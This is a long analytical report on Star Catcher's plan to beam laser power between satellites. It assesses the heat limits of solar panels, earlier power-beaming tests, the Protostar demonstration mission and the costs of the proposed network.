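Even that figure is too favorable, because cells become less efficient as they heat up. They then turn more of the beam into heat, which makes them hotter still. In his model of a panel in orbit, Landis assumes 50 percent efficiency at 25 °C and a relative loss of 0.25 percent for every degree above that. The last column of the table applies that rate of loss to the panel described here.

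| Output compared with sunlight | Laser light needed at 50% efficiency | Temperature if efficiency stays at 50% | Temperature if efficiency falls with heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.8 kW/m² | −18 °C | −37 °C |
| 2 times | 1.6 kW/m² | 30 °C | 34 °C |
| 3 times | 2.4 kW/m² | 63 °C | 93 °C |
| 4 times | 3.3 kW/m² | 88 °C | 153 °C |
| 5 times | 4.1 kW/m² | 108 °C | out of reach |
| 10 times | 8.2 kW/m² | 181 °C | out of reach |

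Because the cells lose efficiency as they heat up, output peaks at just under five times the sunlit level, at an impractical temperature of about 250 °C. Beyond that point, a stronger beam produces less electricity, because the cells lose more from the extra heat than they gain from the extra light. Landis found the same kind of peak. The multiple depends on the cell. One that lost only 0.15 percent per degree could in principle reach ten times its sunlit output, but at more than 280 °C.

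These estimates leave out heat from Earth, which would warm a panel at ordinary temperatures by about 15 degrees and a very hot one by about 5. They also leave out sunlight. If the laser doubled the output of a panel already facing the Sun, the panel would have to shed heat from both sources and would settle at about 72 °C.

Landis puts the practical limit for flat panels without special cooling at about 2 kilowatts of laser light per square meter. On the figures above, that would allow a little over twice their output in sunlight. Ten times that output would require at least four times as much laser light as Landis's limit.

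Spacecraft have worked in sunlight ten times as strong as Earth's, which is roughly what Mercury receives when it is closest to the Sun. NASA's MESSENGER probe, which orbited Mercury from 2011 to 2015, needed special solar panels. Mirrors covered about two thirds of the panels' surface, and the spacecraft tilted the panels away from the Sun to keep them from overheating.

### Short bursts

A panel takes time to warm up, so it could exceed these limits briefly, but the cells store little heat. satsearch's *Triple Junction Solar Cell 3G30C-Advanced (8 x 8 cm)*, a catalog page for an AZUR SPACE product, gives a mass of at most 86 milligrams per square centimeter, or less than a kilogram per square meter. At ten times the normal output, cells with so little mass would warm by about 15 degrees a second if they had nothing behind them.

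The cover glass and the stiff backing slow the heating. If a complete panel needs 3,000 joules per square meter to warm by one degree, a plausible figure for a light design, it would go from its sunlit temperature to 100 °C in about a minute. A panel that had cooled to −70 °C in eclipse would take two or three minutes.

One minute at ten times the usual power provides as much energy as ten minutes of sunlight. That could help with a short maneuver or a brief radio transmission. The radar satellite that needs extra power for ten minutes would need a weaker beam, because a panel nearly reaches its final temperature in that time. Star Catcher has not said how long a client could draw ten times its normal power.

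### Wiring, electronics and batteries

A solar cell's voltage changes little with the strength of the light, so ten times the power means roughly ten times the current. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. If a satellite's wiring normally loses 2 percent of 1,500 watts, or 30 watts, it would lose about 3 kilowatts at ten times the current, a fifth of the new 15-kilowatt output. Landis calculates the same effect inside a cell. In a good gallium arsenide cell under about one sun, internal resistance takes only about 0.3 percent of the power. At ten times the current it would take about 3 percent, so the wiring outside the cells is the bigger problem.

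The current next reaches the power electronics, which set the panel's voltage and divide the power between the battery and the equipment. Engineers choose these parts to suit the panels, with some margin, because until now no one expected a panel to produce several times its rated output. Many controllers would not draw the excess power. The panel would still absorb the light, and the energy not drawn as electricity would heat it. With no current flowing, a beam meant to double the panel's output would warm it to about 88 °C instead of 30 °C.

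Batteries also limit how much power a satellite can accept. Suppose a 1,500-watt satellite carries 3 kilowatt-hours of batteries, several times what one eclipse uses. If it received 15 kilowatts and used only its normal 1,500 watts, the other 13.5 kilowatts would fill an empty battery in about 13 minutes. Satellite batteries normally recharge over most of an hour or longer, and charging them much faster wears them out and can damage them. Equipment that used the power directly would avoid this problem, but the satellite would have to get rid of ten times its usual heat.

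Lin and colleagues make the general point that high efficiency at one stage does not guarantee useful power at the end, because the cooling or the electronics can limit output even when the cells do not. Without new hardware, an existing satellite can therefore use only as much beamed power as its weakest part can handle. Manufacturers know these limits for each model, but Star Catcher's figure of two to ten times does not account for them.

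### Uneven light

A laser beam is dimmer toward its edge, so if a panel is as wide as the beam, its outermost cells might receive only about a seventh as much light as those at the center.

Panels contain strings of cells wired in series. As with the layers of a triple-junction cell, the dimmest cell in a string limits the current. Space panels have some protection against shadows. satsearch's *Triple Junction Solar Cell 3G30C-Advanced with Integrated Protection Diode* describes a cell with a built-in bypass diode, a one-way path that lets current go around a shaded cell. The diode protects the string, but the bypassed cell contributes nothing, and the diode also has to carry the larger current.

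A node could even out the light by making its beam much wider than the panel, but more of the light would then miss. The Chiba researchers instead mixed the light with a pair of lenses, each made of many small lenses. Efficiency rose by about 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points, but the optical system lost 19 percent of the red light, 29 percent of the 850-nanometer light and more than half of the rest. Much of that loss came from coatings meant for visible light, and a better design could avoid it.

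Using several colors is also harder over long distances because longer wavelengths make wider spots. With the Chiba lasers and a shared telescope, the spot at 1,550 nanometers would be 2.4 times as wide as the red one. The center of the panel would get too much red light and the edges too little. The node could widen the red beam to match, but would lose the tighter focus that short wavelengths allow.

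### Turning the panels

Rush said on The Space Show that clients would not have to change their orientation to receive power. This is true for some satellites during part of each orbit, because when the Sun is overhead, panels that face it also face the nodes, which orbit higher than the client.

A dawn-dusk orbit is less convenient, because the Sun sits near the horizon and the panels face sideways. At Star Catcher's planned altitude and range, a node would always be at least 21 degrees above the horizontal of a client at 550 kilometers. At best, its beam would strike the panels 21 degrees from head-on, losing only 7 percent of the light. When the node was directly overhead, the beam would meet the panels edge-on and deliver no power.

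Eclipse is worse because, halfway through it, the Sun is behind Earth, so panels that keep following the Sun point down at the planet with their backs to the nodes. A client would have to turn them over to receive any power. Many satellites have motors that can do this with new commands and no retrofit. A satellite with panels fixed to its body would have to turn around entirely, which might point its antennas or cameras the wrong way.

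### Aging

According to Landis, heat wears out cells through long periods at high temperature and through the mechanical stress of repeated warming and cooling. Beamed power could reduce or increase that stress. On every orbit, a panel cools toward about −70 °C in Earth's shadow and then warms again. A steady, moderate beam would keep it warmer in eclipse and reduce the temperature swing, while short bursts at high power would add hot peaks to the cycle. A client would want results from long tests before agreeing to regular bursts.

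### How much of the promise holds

Star Catcher's evidence comes from ground tests at Kennedy Space Center in 2025. The company reports that it delivered one to ten suns of laser light to several commercial panels with single- and triple-junction cells, including a triple-junction model that Astro Digital flies on its satellites. These tests support the claim that ordinary panels can receive the company's beams.

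The tests don't settle whether a panel can make ten times its usual power in orbit. The ten-suns figure measures the light reaching the panel, while the promise to customers is about the electricity it produces. The company gives no temperatures, exposure times or before-and-after output for any panel. The panels were also in air, which carried away heat as the vacuum of orbit would not. The whole campaign delivered a little over 10 megajoules, or about two and a half hours at its record output of 1.1 kilowatts.

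The promise that client satellites will need no retrofit is most believable when a satellite needs no more power than it was designed for. A laser that gave a panel its normal output during eclipse would leave it cooler than sunlight does, and the wiring and electronics would carry only their usual load. The promise is also believable for restoring an old satellite to full power. If its panels have lost 30 percent of their output, they must produce about 1.4 times what they now produce in sunlight, which is well within the heat limit. Landis suggested both uses in 1991.

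Twice the original power is also realistic for the panel itself, if the satellite's electronics can handle the extra power and the beam is reasonably even. Beyond about three times, heat becomes the main obstacle to continuous use. A customer who wanted ten times the power for long periods would need panels designed for it, with thick contacts, heat-resistant joints and a way to spread the heat over a larger surface. Suitable cells exist. *Advances in multijunction solar cells* cites one that reached 47.1 percent efficiency under light concentrated 143 times. A new satellite could carry them, but an existing one would need the kind of retrofit that Star Catcher says its customers can avoid.

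## What had earlier tests shown, and what does Protostar add?

Before Protostar, engineers had sent power by laser across 1.45 meters in orbit and 8.6 kilometers on the ground, but no one is known to have sent it from one free-flying satellite to another. Star Catcher had separately powered ordinary solar panels with lasers on the ground and tested its tracking software in orbit. It built Protostar to do both at once in space. The test starts with an easy target, because Protostar will release the receiving cubesat itself.

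### Power beaming in orbit

The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) ran the first known laser power link in orbit, on the International Space Station. The experiment, called the Space Wireless Energy Laser Link (SWELL), launched on March 14, 2023. *First In-Space Laser Power Beaming Experiment Surpasses 100 Days* (Hamisevicz, 2023) reports that the receiver produced about 1.5 watts almost continuously, with an end-to-end efficiency of about 11 percent. That efficiency was more than ten times the team's goal, which implies a goal of about 1 percent.

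SWELL's laser and receiver sat in the same piece of equipment, as Antipov notes, so the laser never had to find or follow its target. The experiment was mainly a test of endurance, and by June 29, 2023, it had passed 100 days of operation. A steady 1.5 watts over 100 days is about 13 megajoules, more energy than Star Catcher's far more powerful lasers delivered in their whole Kennedy Space Center campaign. SWELL gives good reason to think that a laser and solar cells can work together in orbit for months at low power. A commercial power node would send roughly a thousand times as much power and have far more heat to get rid of.

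A team at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) beamed power in orbit in the same year, but with microwaves. Its experiment, MAPLE, had a flexible array of small transmitters and two receivers about a foot (30 centimeters) away, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Each receiver turned the microwaves into enough electricity to light an LED. The team lit each LED in turn without moving any part of the array, by changing the timing of the transmitters so that their waves added up at one receiver or the other.

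Caltech also detected the beam on a laboratory roof in Pasadena on May 22, 2023. The signal arrived at the expected time, with the frequency shift expected from a transmitter in orbit. But a radio receiver can detect far less than a billionth of a watt, so the test showed that the array could aim at Earth, not that it could deliver useful power there. Caltech has since ended the mission.

Ali Hajimiri, a leader of the project, said that to the team's knowledge no one had transferred energy wirelessly in space before. Hamisevicz says an earlier NRL device, LEctenna, was the first to do so, in orbit in 2020. None of these experiments sent usable power from one spacecraft to another.

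### DARPA's distance record

DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, set the distance record on the ground. In New Mexico tests that DARPA (2025) announced in May, a receiver 8.6 kilometers from the laser delivered more than 800 watts for 30 seconds. The best earlier result for which power was published was 230 watts over 1.7 kilometers for 25 seconds.

Thirty seconds at 800 watts comes to 24 kilojoules, enough to warm a cup of water by about 23 degrees. The tests transferred more than a megajoule in total, most of it in other runs, and the team used some of the energy to make popcorn.

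Unlike a satellite's solar panel, the receiver took in the beam through a small opening. A curved mirror then spread the light over dozens of solar cells around the inside, and very little light could get back out through the opening. Teravec Technologies designed the receiver and, with its partners, finished it in about three months, accepting some compromises to save time.

DARPA measured an efficiency of more than 20 percent from laser light to electricity, but only at shorter distances. At 20 percent, producing 800 watts of electricity would take 4 kilowatts of laser light. The laser probably had to supply more than that over the full 8.6 kilometers.

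SWELL's 11 percent is an end-to-end figure that most likely starts with the electricity that ran the laser, so it probably can't be compared directly with this 20 percent. If that laser turned 40 percent of its electricity into light, SWELL turned more than a quarter of that light back into electricity, which would make its short link the more efficient of the two.

DARPA kept both the laser and the receiver on the ground to maximize interference from the atmosphere. A level path of 8.6 kilometers near the ground contains about as much air as a vertical path to space. It also has much more turbulence, which bends and breaks up a beam, because the warm ground stirs the lowest air the most. Satellites have no air between them, so in this one respect DARPA's test was harder than anything Star Catcher will face in orbit.

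The NRL team that measured the result was part of DARPA's program (Crabtree, 2025, *Naval Research Laboratory Scientists Recognized by DARPA*). Paul Jaffe, who managed the program for DARPA, had earlier led SWELL. A government laboratory with long experience of power beaming therefore took the measurements, but it was not fully independent of the program. The figures for Star Catcher's ground tests come from the company.

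### Star Catcher's ground tests

Star Catcher's stadium test in March 2025 sent about 100 watts over 100 meters to off-the-shelf solar panels, according to the Space Frontier Foundation. In SatNow's *Star Catcher Successfully Demonstrates Space Power Beaming Technology*, Rush calls it the company's first end-to-end test, meaning the equipment both sent and collected the energy. It isn't clear whether the 100 watts was light or electricity. A panel that converts 20 percent of sunlight would need 500 watts of light to produce 100 watts of electricity.

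The test used concentrated sunlight. It showed that the team could collect light and aim it at a panel, but the team had not yet tested the lasers that the power nodes depend on.

Star Catcher ran its next tests in late 2025, using lasers at the Launch and Landing Facility, the former Space Shuttle runway at Kennedy Space Center. Ex Terra's *Optical Power Beaming Demonstration Conducted at Kennedy Space Center* reports that commercial solar panels there produced more than 1.1 kilowatts of electricity, beating DARPA's 800 watts. Star Catcher also charged the batteries of Moon RACER, a lunar vehicle from Intuitive Machines, according to heise online.

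Reports differ on the distance. Energy Central's *Space Startup Beams More Laser Energy to Panels Than Ever Before* gives it as 1 kilometer, citing Bloomberg, while heise online writes that Star Catcher gave neither the distance nor the duration. Both could be right, since Star Catcher may have told Bloomberg the distance but left it out of its announcement.

One kilometer is the best available figure for the distance of Star Catcher's test, and it is plausible. The runway is about 4.6 kilometers long, so a test along it could not have come near DARPA's 8.6 kilometers. Star Catcher would also have had good reason to advertise a distance record if it had set one. However, Energy Central's summary is not entirely precise, since it mentions a single infrared laser while Ex Terra describes a set of lasers at several wavelengths.

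Energy Central also wrongly calls the result the most electricity anyone has ever sent wirelessly on Earth. In 1975, engineers at NASA's Goldstone site in California recovered more than 30 kilowatts from a microwave beam over about 1.5 kilometers. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Star Catcher claims new record for wireless optical power transmission* (2025) correctly describes the claim as a record for optical power, meaning power sent as light.

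### Why more watts over a shorter distance is a different record

Star Catcher holds the record for power, and DARPA still holds the record for distance. At short range, a team can raise the power by adding lasers and solar panels, as long as the panels stay cool enough. Reaching farther requires a better beam and steadier aim. At 8.6 kilometers, the beam passes through 8.6 times as much air as at 1 kilometer, and the same angular error in aim moves it 8.6 times as far off target.

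The receivers also differed. DARPA's could capture the beam through a small opening, but no satellite carries one like it. Star Catcher used the kind of panels its customers already have, so its result is better evidence of whether the service could work without new hardware. DARPA's test is more useful for judging how well a powerful beam can be held on a distant target.

Both tests covered far shorter distances than Star Catcher plans in space. An ideal beam from a 10-centimeter telescope would make a spot about 18 centimeters wide at 8.6 kilometers and 21 meters wide at 1,000 kilometers. The air is the main difficulty on the ground, but between satellites hundreds of kilometers apart, the main difficulties are the spreading of the beam and the precision of the aim, which a runway test can hardly measure.

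The Kennedy results are good evidence that the company can build powerful lasers with colors that suit ordinary solar panels, but little evidence that it can hit those panels from another orbit. Rush therefore went too far when, in Ex Terra's report, he called the results "definitive proof of the soundness and maturity of our approach" to an orbital grid.

### Tracking from a moving platform

In late 2025, Star Catcher's Sextant Alpha mission tested the company's software for finding and tracking spacecraft, which is part of the problem of aiming a power beam. The software ran on a satellite belonging to Loft Orbital, which hosts other companies' equipment and software in orbit. The mission did not beam power between satellites, and SpaceNews' *Star Catcher raises $65 million for space power grid* describes it as a test of supporting technology.

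The Journal of Space Commerce reports that the software worked at distances "representative of commercial power beaming operations." Star Catcher wants to serve clients up to 2,000 kilometers away, so the phrase could mean anything from a few hundred kilometers upward. Accuracy matters more than distance, though. Many satellites can point their bodies to within about a hundredth of a degree, or 175 microradians, which is an error of 175 meters at 1,000 kilometers. A power node has to point more than a hundred times more accurately, which requires a fast-steering mirror and a sensor to guide it.

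Sextant Alpha could show that the software correctly calculates where to point and turns the satellite smoothly to follow a target. The last and finest stage of aiming depends on the transmitting satellite's optics, so Star Catcher can test it properly only with its own hardware.

Another startup, Overview Energy, has beamed power from a moving airplane. According to TechSpot, a small Cessna flying 5 kilometers above the ground used an array of lasers to send energy to solar panels below. A battery in the airplane took the place of a satellite's solar panels, and an optical system kept the beam on the ground panels as the airplane moved.

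An airplane passing 5 kilometers overhead at 80 meters a second has to turn its beam by about 0.9 degrees a second to stay on target. Two satellites passing 1,000 kilometers apart at 7 kilometers a second would need only 0.4 degrees a second. Tracking its target smoothly was therefore at least as hard for the airplane, which also had to cope with engine vibration and bumpy air. But the airplane was much closer to its target, and at 5 kilometers an error of 20 microradians moves the beam by just 10 centimeters.

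The table compares the tests with what Star Catcher plans for Protostar.

| Test | Power received | Distance | Duration | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWELL, space station, 2023 | About 1.5 W | 1.45 m | Over 100 days | Solar cells in the same unit as the laser |
| Caltech, orbit, 2023 (microwaves) | Enough to light an LED | About 30 cm | Not known | Two small receiver arrays |
| Star Catcher, stadium, March 2025 (sunlight) | About 100 W | 100 m | Not known | Off-the-shelf solar panels |
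| DARPA, New Mexico, 2025 | Over 800 W | 8.6 km | 30 seconds | Specially built light trap |
| Star Catcher, Kennedy Space Center, late 2025 | Over 1.1 kW | Probably 1 km | Not known; over 10 MJ in all | Off-the-shelf solar panels |
| Star Catcher, Sextant Alpha, late 2025 | None; tracking only | "Representative" of commercial use | Not known | None |
| Overview Energy, airplane | Not known | 5 km | Not known | Solar panels on the ground |
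| Protostar, launched October 2026 | "Measurable" power planned | Starts close and grows | Not known | Off-the-shelf panel on a cubesat |

### What Protostar will try to do

Protostar will release a cubesat with an off-the-shelf solar panel, find it, track it and aim a laser at the panel. Rabie reports that the mission will also test how Protostar collects its energy, which makes the mission Star Catcher's first test in space of the whole process, from collecting sunlight to receiving power. According to Antipov, engineers will measure how much power the cubesat receives at each distance as it drifts away and compare the results with their calculations.

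Neither Rabie nor Antipov gives the satellite's size, the power of its laser or the greatest distance at which it will try to send power. Leong describes the goal as the first "measurable" beaming of laser energy between two spacecraft. That is a low standard, because a satellite can easily measure a few thousandths of a watt from a solar panel. Protostar could therefore meet the goal with less power than SWELL delivered, and sending that power 2 meters to the cubesat would break SWELL's distance record.

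The choice of target also makes the test easier. The Space Frontier Foundation said the first test in orbit would beam power to a commercial satellite, but Protostar uses its own receiver. This is a sensible way to begin, because the company controls both ends of the link and doesn't risk damaging anyone else's spacecraft. Rush told SpaceNews that the company was taking a "crawl-walk-run approach," with several demonstrations in orbit after those on the ground.

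### How the cubesat drifts away

The speed and direction of the release will largely decide how long the engineers have at each distance. Two satellites in orbit don't simply move apart in a straight line. If Protostar pushes the cubesat forward along its path, the cubesat rises into a slightly higher orbit, takes longer to go around and ends up behind. The gap after each orbit is

gap per orbit = 3 × release speed × orbital period.

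At an altitude of 550 kilometers, where an orbit takes 96 minutes, a forward push of 10 centimeters a second would open a gap of 1.7 kilometers per orbit, or about 26 kilometers a day. Star Catcher would then have several days to test at ranges below 100 kilometers. A push of 1 meter a second would widen the gap ten times as fast, leaving about nine hours for those tests.

A cubesat pushed straight up, down or to the side would return near Protostar after each orbit, with almost no lasting drift. That would allow repeated tests at short range but add a risk of collision. Over days and weeks, drag from the thin upper atmosphere would also cause drift, because it slows a light cubesat and a heavier satellite at different rates. If Protostar has thrusters, it could correct the drift and hold its distance.

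For most of the test, the cubesat will probably fly well ahead of Protostar or well behind it, on nearly the same orbit. Protostar will have to turn once per orbit to keep the cubesat in view, as a satellite that always faces Earth does. The cubesat will move slowly across Protostar's view, so even from 100 kilometers away the laser will have to aim only about 7 centimeters ahead of it.

### Measuring the power

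The engineers have to separate the laser's contribution to a panel's output from sunlight's. A 10-by-30-centimeter panel, which would fit on the side of a common size of cubesat, makes about 12 watts when it faces the Sun. If it tilts away by 10 degrees, its output drops by about 0.2 watts. A change of that size could easily hide a weak laser signal.

They can avoid the problem by testing in eclipse, when the panel makes no power from sunlight. Protostar would then have to run its laser from a battery, because it will enter Earth's shadow at nearly the same time as the cubesat. In sunlight, they could switch the laser on and off in a regular pattern and look for that pattern in the panel's output. If the output rose by half a watt each time the laser came on, the extra power would almost certainly come from the beam.

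Comparing the results with predictions is the most informative part of the plan. At short range, the whole beam lands on the panel even if the aim is unsteady, so the difference between good and poor aim appears only as the distance grows.

An example of the effect assumes a 10-watt laser with a wavelength of 850 nanometers, a 10-centimeter telescope and a round panel 20 centimeters wide that turns half of the light it catches into electricity. These are not Protostar's specifications. Turyshev's formula gives the share of light that the panel catches from a shaking beam.

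| Distance | Electricity with 1 microradian of jitter | Electricity with 10 microradians of jitter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5.0 W | 5.0 W |
| 10 km | 4.8 W | 1.8 W |
| 50 km | 1.0 W | 0.09 W |
| 100 km | 0.3 W | 0.02 W |

The steady satellite and the shaky one deliver the same power at 1 kilometer, but at 50 kilometers the steady one delivers more than ten times as much. If Protostar sent 5 watts over 1 kilometer, that result alone would not show which of the two satellites Star Catcher had built.

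How the power falls short would also help engineers find the cause. If the cells convert less light than expected, the power will be too low by the same proportion at every distance. A beam that spreads too much will give a steady but weak signal at long range, while a trembling beam will make the signal flicker as the spot moves on and off the panel. If the aim is off by a constant amount, engineers can sweep the beam slowly across the cubesat to find the direction that gives the most power.

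Comparing predicted with measured power is most convincing when the prediction comes first. With enough unknown quantities to adjust, including the panel's angle and temperature, the engineers could make their predictions match almost any measurements afterwards. If Star Catcher published the power it expected at each distance before releasing the measurements, outsiders could judge how well the company understands its system.

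### Where the mission stands

The latest known report on Protostar's progress is Antipov's article of October 2, 2026, the day after the launch. The satellite was then in orbit, but Star Catcher still had to bring it into service before trying to send power. No news of the cubesat's release, a first beam or a fault seems to have become public by early December 2026.

Two months of silence is not a sign of failure. Operators usually spend weeks checking a new satellite's power, radio and pointing before they turn on its main equipment. Star Catcher also has good reason to delay releasing the cubesat until everything else works, because the cubesat will start to drift away at once and Protostar may have no way to catch up with it. The company might also wait for a full set of measurements before announcing a result, or not disclose a minor fault while trying to fix it.

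### What different results would mean

Protostar would fully succeed if it delivered close to the predicted amounts of power at several distances and repeated this on different days. That would show that one satellite can find another, hold a laser on its solar panel and deliver electricity to it. It would also give investors better evidence than any ground test can.

How much progress would depend on the distance. To hit a panel 20 centimeters wide, the beam can miss the center by no more than 10 centimeters:

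| Distance to the cubesat | Largest aiming error that still hits the panel |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 1,000 microradians |
| 1 km | 100 microradians |
| 10 km | 10 microradians |
| 100 km | 1 microradian |

An error of 1,000 microradians is about 0.06 degrees, and an ordinary satellite can do better than that just by turning its body, so success at 100 meters would prove very little about aiming. Success at 100 kilometers would take the same accuracy as hitting a panel 2 meters wide from 1,000 kilometers, which is close to what a commercial node would have to do. If Star Catcher announces a success, the distance at which the cubesat still received most of the expected power will be more informative than the peak power.

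Protostar could partly succeed in several ways. It might track the cubesat well but deliver less power than expected, which would suggest a problem with the laser, the optics or the match between the laser's colors and the panel. It might deliver the right amount nearby but fail to keep the beam on the panel at a few kilometers, which would suggest a problem with fine aiming. Or it might send power only in short bursts because the laser or battery grew too hot. Any of these results would still be a first and would give the company something specific to fix before its planned second mission.

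A failure might teach very little about power beaming. New satellites often fail for ordinary reasons, such as a dead radio, a software fault or a battery that won't charge, and the cubesat could get stuck in its dispenser. If Protostar never fires its laser, it won't show whether one satellite can power another. It would be more worrying if the satellite worked normally, released the cubesat and fired the laser, but could not hold the beam on a panel a few hundred meters away. Aiming at that range requires so little accuracy that Star Catcher would have to explain the miss before anyone could take its plans to beam power 1,000 kilometers seriously.

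### What the test can't settle

Even if the test succeeds completely, powering a paying customer's satellite would be much harder. Protostar will have the cubesat's position at the moment of release and can track it from there. A power node would have to find a client that it had never been near, using a predicted position that could be wrong by much more than the width of the beam. Star Catcher also designed the cubesat's mission around the test, so the cubesat can turn its panel toward the laser, report its position and send back measurements at any time, whereas a customer's satellite has other work to do. If the cubesat carries a beacon or reflector to help Protostar find it, the test also won't show how a node would find a client without one.

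The two spacecraft will share nearly the same orbit, so the test won't include a fast crossing, in which a node has to keep adjusting how far ahead of the client it aims. A beam that works well on a slowly drifting cubesat could still miss during one. The shared orbit also prevents Protostar from using newly collected solar energy to power a receiver in darkness, although power during eclipse is one of the most useful services a network could sell.

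Another gap is the amount of power. Antipov points out that even the 1.1 kilowatts from the Kennedy tests would be too little for a large communications satellite, and far too little for an orbital data center. A 10 by 30 centimeter cubesat panel needs only about 24 watts of laser light to match its output in sunlight, if it converts half of that light. Under Landis's heat limit, it could take about 60 watts continuously. Protostar can therefore show that the aiming works without testing the kilowatt lasers, large lenses and radiators that a commercial node would need.

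A small panel could still provide evidence about Star Catcher's promise of two to ten times more power. At close range, Protostar could concentrate a modest laser on the panel at several times the intensity of sunlight, and the cubesat could record the panel's output and temperature. The test would show how the panel performs in a vacuum, which the Kennedy tests could not. Star Catcher would need to hold the beam steady for at least several minutes, because a cold panel can briefly produce a high output before it heats up.

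## What would the full network deliver, and what would it have to cost?

The planned Star Catcher Network would send out about 20 megawatts of laser light, which clients could turn into perhaps 8 megawatts of electricity. A client that needs steady power could probably supply its own for $2 to $20 per kilowatt-hour, and at those prices it would be hard to recover the cost of the nodes. Operators who need power for only minutes a day, or whose satellites are failing, could afford much higher prices, but they would buy little energy.

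### The published design

Star Catcher's plan has changed little since July 2024, when Rush told Via Satellite (2024) that about 200 satellites could cover low Earth orbit. Ahmad gave the fullest description in October 2025, and later reports adjusted some of the figures.

| Feature | Published figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | About 200 | Via Satellite, July 2024; Ahmad, October 2025 |
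| Altitude | 1,500–2,000 km | Via Satellite, July 2024 |
| | About 1,500 km | Ahmad, October 2025; The Space Show, June 2026 |
| Size of a node | 15–20 m on each side | Ahmad, October 2025 |
| Reach | 2,000 km, to clients 150–1,500 km up | Ahmad, October 2025 |
| Clients served at once | Up to 40 | Ahmad, October 2025 |
| | Up to 50 | New Space Economy, May 2026 |
| Power of a node | 100 W to 100 kW | Ahmad, October 2025 |
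| | About 100 kW, shared among several beams | The Space Show, June 2026 |

Ahmad calls the nodes small satellites, but a node 20 meters on each side would cover nearly as much area as a basketball court.

Two hundred nodes would be enough for continuous coverage. A node with a reach of 2,000 kilometers covers about 1.4 percent of the orbital shell at 550 kilometers. If all 200 were evenly spread, a client there would have about three within range at any moment. With only the first 20 in orbit, a client would have one within range at most 28 percent of the time.

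Rush compares the network to cell towers, which many customers share. The nodes would move, though, so clients would often have to switch from one to the next. A node and a client stay within range of each other for less than six minutes if their paths cross at right angles, and for about 40 minutes if they travel in the same direction in the same plane. At every switch, the new node has to find the client and settle its beam on the panels before it can deliver any power.

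The nodes also need sunlight, but at 1,500 kilometers a node can spend up to 35 of every 116 minutes in Earth's shadow. The higher relay satellites would power it during that time, with additional losses from the second laser transmission.

### From Protostar to a working network

Star Catcher plans to build up to the full network in three steps, starting with Protostar. The next satellite, which Ahmad calls DemoSat-2, would send single-digit kilowatts. Commercial nodes of around 100 kilowatts would follow.

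In October 2025, Star Catcher expected to launch DemoSat-2 about 12 months after its first test in orbit. Twelve months from Protostar's launch would be around October 2027. The second mission was in development by May 2026, according to Ex Terra's *Star Catcher $65 Million Round Targets First-Ever Orbital Power Beaming Demonstration*. In late September, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *«Розетка» в космосе* (2026) that the company was developing a larger satellite to supply customers as well as demonstrate the technology.

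Star Catcher is targeting the end of the decade, but reports differ on what should exist by then. Antipov writes that the company expects to have begun deploying the commercial network, while Rabie describes the aim as an operational grid. Starting deployment by then looks possible, but finishing looks very unlikely. Even if the first commercial node flew in late 2028, the company would have to launch about eight a month to have 200 in orbit by the end of 2030.

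Protostar flew ten months later than first planned, and the remaining steps are larger because a commercial node would have to send at least ten times as much power as DemoSat-2.

### Does the output add up?

A node 20 meters square intercepts about 544 kilowatts of sunlight. It has to convert 18 percent of that sunlight to send out 100 kilowatts of laser light. A node 15 meters square intercepts only 306 kilowatts and would have to convert 33 percent.

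The larger node is possible with very good parts. Solar cells that convert 40 percent of concentrated sunlight into electricity, and lasers that turn 45 percent of that electricity into light, would have a combined efficiency of 18 percent. Turyshev's figures for current space hardware give only 8 to 13 percent. At that efficiency, the larger node would send out 46 to 72 kilowatts of light and the smaller one 26 to 40.

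This assumes that the 100 kilowatts refers to light leaving the node. Rush speaks of what a node can "deliver," which could also mean electricity at the client. In that case, the node would have to send about 250 kilowatts of light, or 46 percent of the sunlight it intercepts. Even the best laboratory cells and lasers combined could not convert that large a share.

Heat would also affect the node's size. Lasers that are 45 percent efficient would produce more than 120 kilowatts of waste heat while emitting a 100-kilowatt beam. The node would need roughly 150 square meters of radiator, with both faces open to space, to shed that heat near room temperature.

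If every node reached 100 kilowatts, the network would send 20 megawatts of light. If 80 percent of that light landed on clients' panels and half of what landed became electricity, clients would receive 8 megawatts. That is about 1 percent of the 840 megawatts that Star Catcher expected satellites to need by 2030. The network could help some satellites at times, but nearly all of the power in orbit would still come from sunlight on satellites' own panels.

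A node that divided 100 kilowatts equally among 40 clients would send each of them 2.5 kilowatts of light, enough for about 1 kilowatt of electricity. With 50 clients, each would get about 0.8 kilowatts of electricity. Rush told Via Satellite that newer uses such as direct links to mobile phones need 5 to 20 kilowatts. An extra kilowatt would raise a typical satellite's power from 1.5 to 2.5 kilowatts, half the low end of that range.

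A node would have to send a 1,500-watt client about 34 kilowatts of light to raise its power to 15 kilowatts. It could do that for about three clients at a time, if their panels could withstand the heat. Star Catcher's figures of 40 clients per node and ten times more power are therefore upper limits that no node could reach at the same time.

Serving 40 clients at once would also take 40 separately aimed beams. Each would need a finely pointed telescope about a meter wide to keep its spot small at long range. A node could carry fewer telescopes and switch each one between clients, which would run on batteries between turns. The published descriptions mention several beams and adaptive mirrors but don't give the number of telescopes per node, which could greatly affect the node's cost.

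### The break-even price

Star Catcher has not published a price, but a buyer can work out the most it should pay for steady power:

break-even price = cost of supplying the power itself / energy supplied over the equipment's life.

Suppose a new satellite at 550 kilometers needs an extra kilowatt, day and night, for five years, or 43,800 kilowatt-hours in total. That takes about four square meters of solar panel and about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of battery. With a battery that size, each eclipse uses only a quarter of the capacity, so the battery wears out slowly.

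With electronics and supports, the panels and battery might weigh 40 kilograms. Launching them on a shared ride at $7,000 a kilogram would cost $280,000. Much larger rockets may reduce that. NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024) assumes that SpaceX's Starship could carry 100 tonnes to low orbit for $100 million, or $1,000 a kilogram. At that price the launch would cost $40,000, though nobody has offered it. The Aerospace Corporation (2026) finds that rockets of this class can cover their costs only if operators reuse them often enough.

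Drag adds very little at this altitude. An electric thruster would use about half a kilogram of propellant over five years to offset the drag on four square meters of panel. At 350 kilometers, where the air is roughly thirty times denser, it would use about 15 kilograms.

Hardware is the most uncertain cost, because builders rarely publish what they pay. The table uses assumed costs of $600,000 for equipment built in small numbers with triple-junction cells and $60,000 for mass-produced equipment with silicon cells.

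| Hardware for 1 kW | Launch price per kg | Total cost | Break-even price per kWh | Most a node could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $7,000 | $880,000 | $20 | $17.6 million |
| $600,000 | $1,000 | $640,000 | $15 | $12.8 million |
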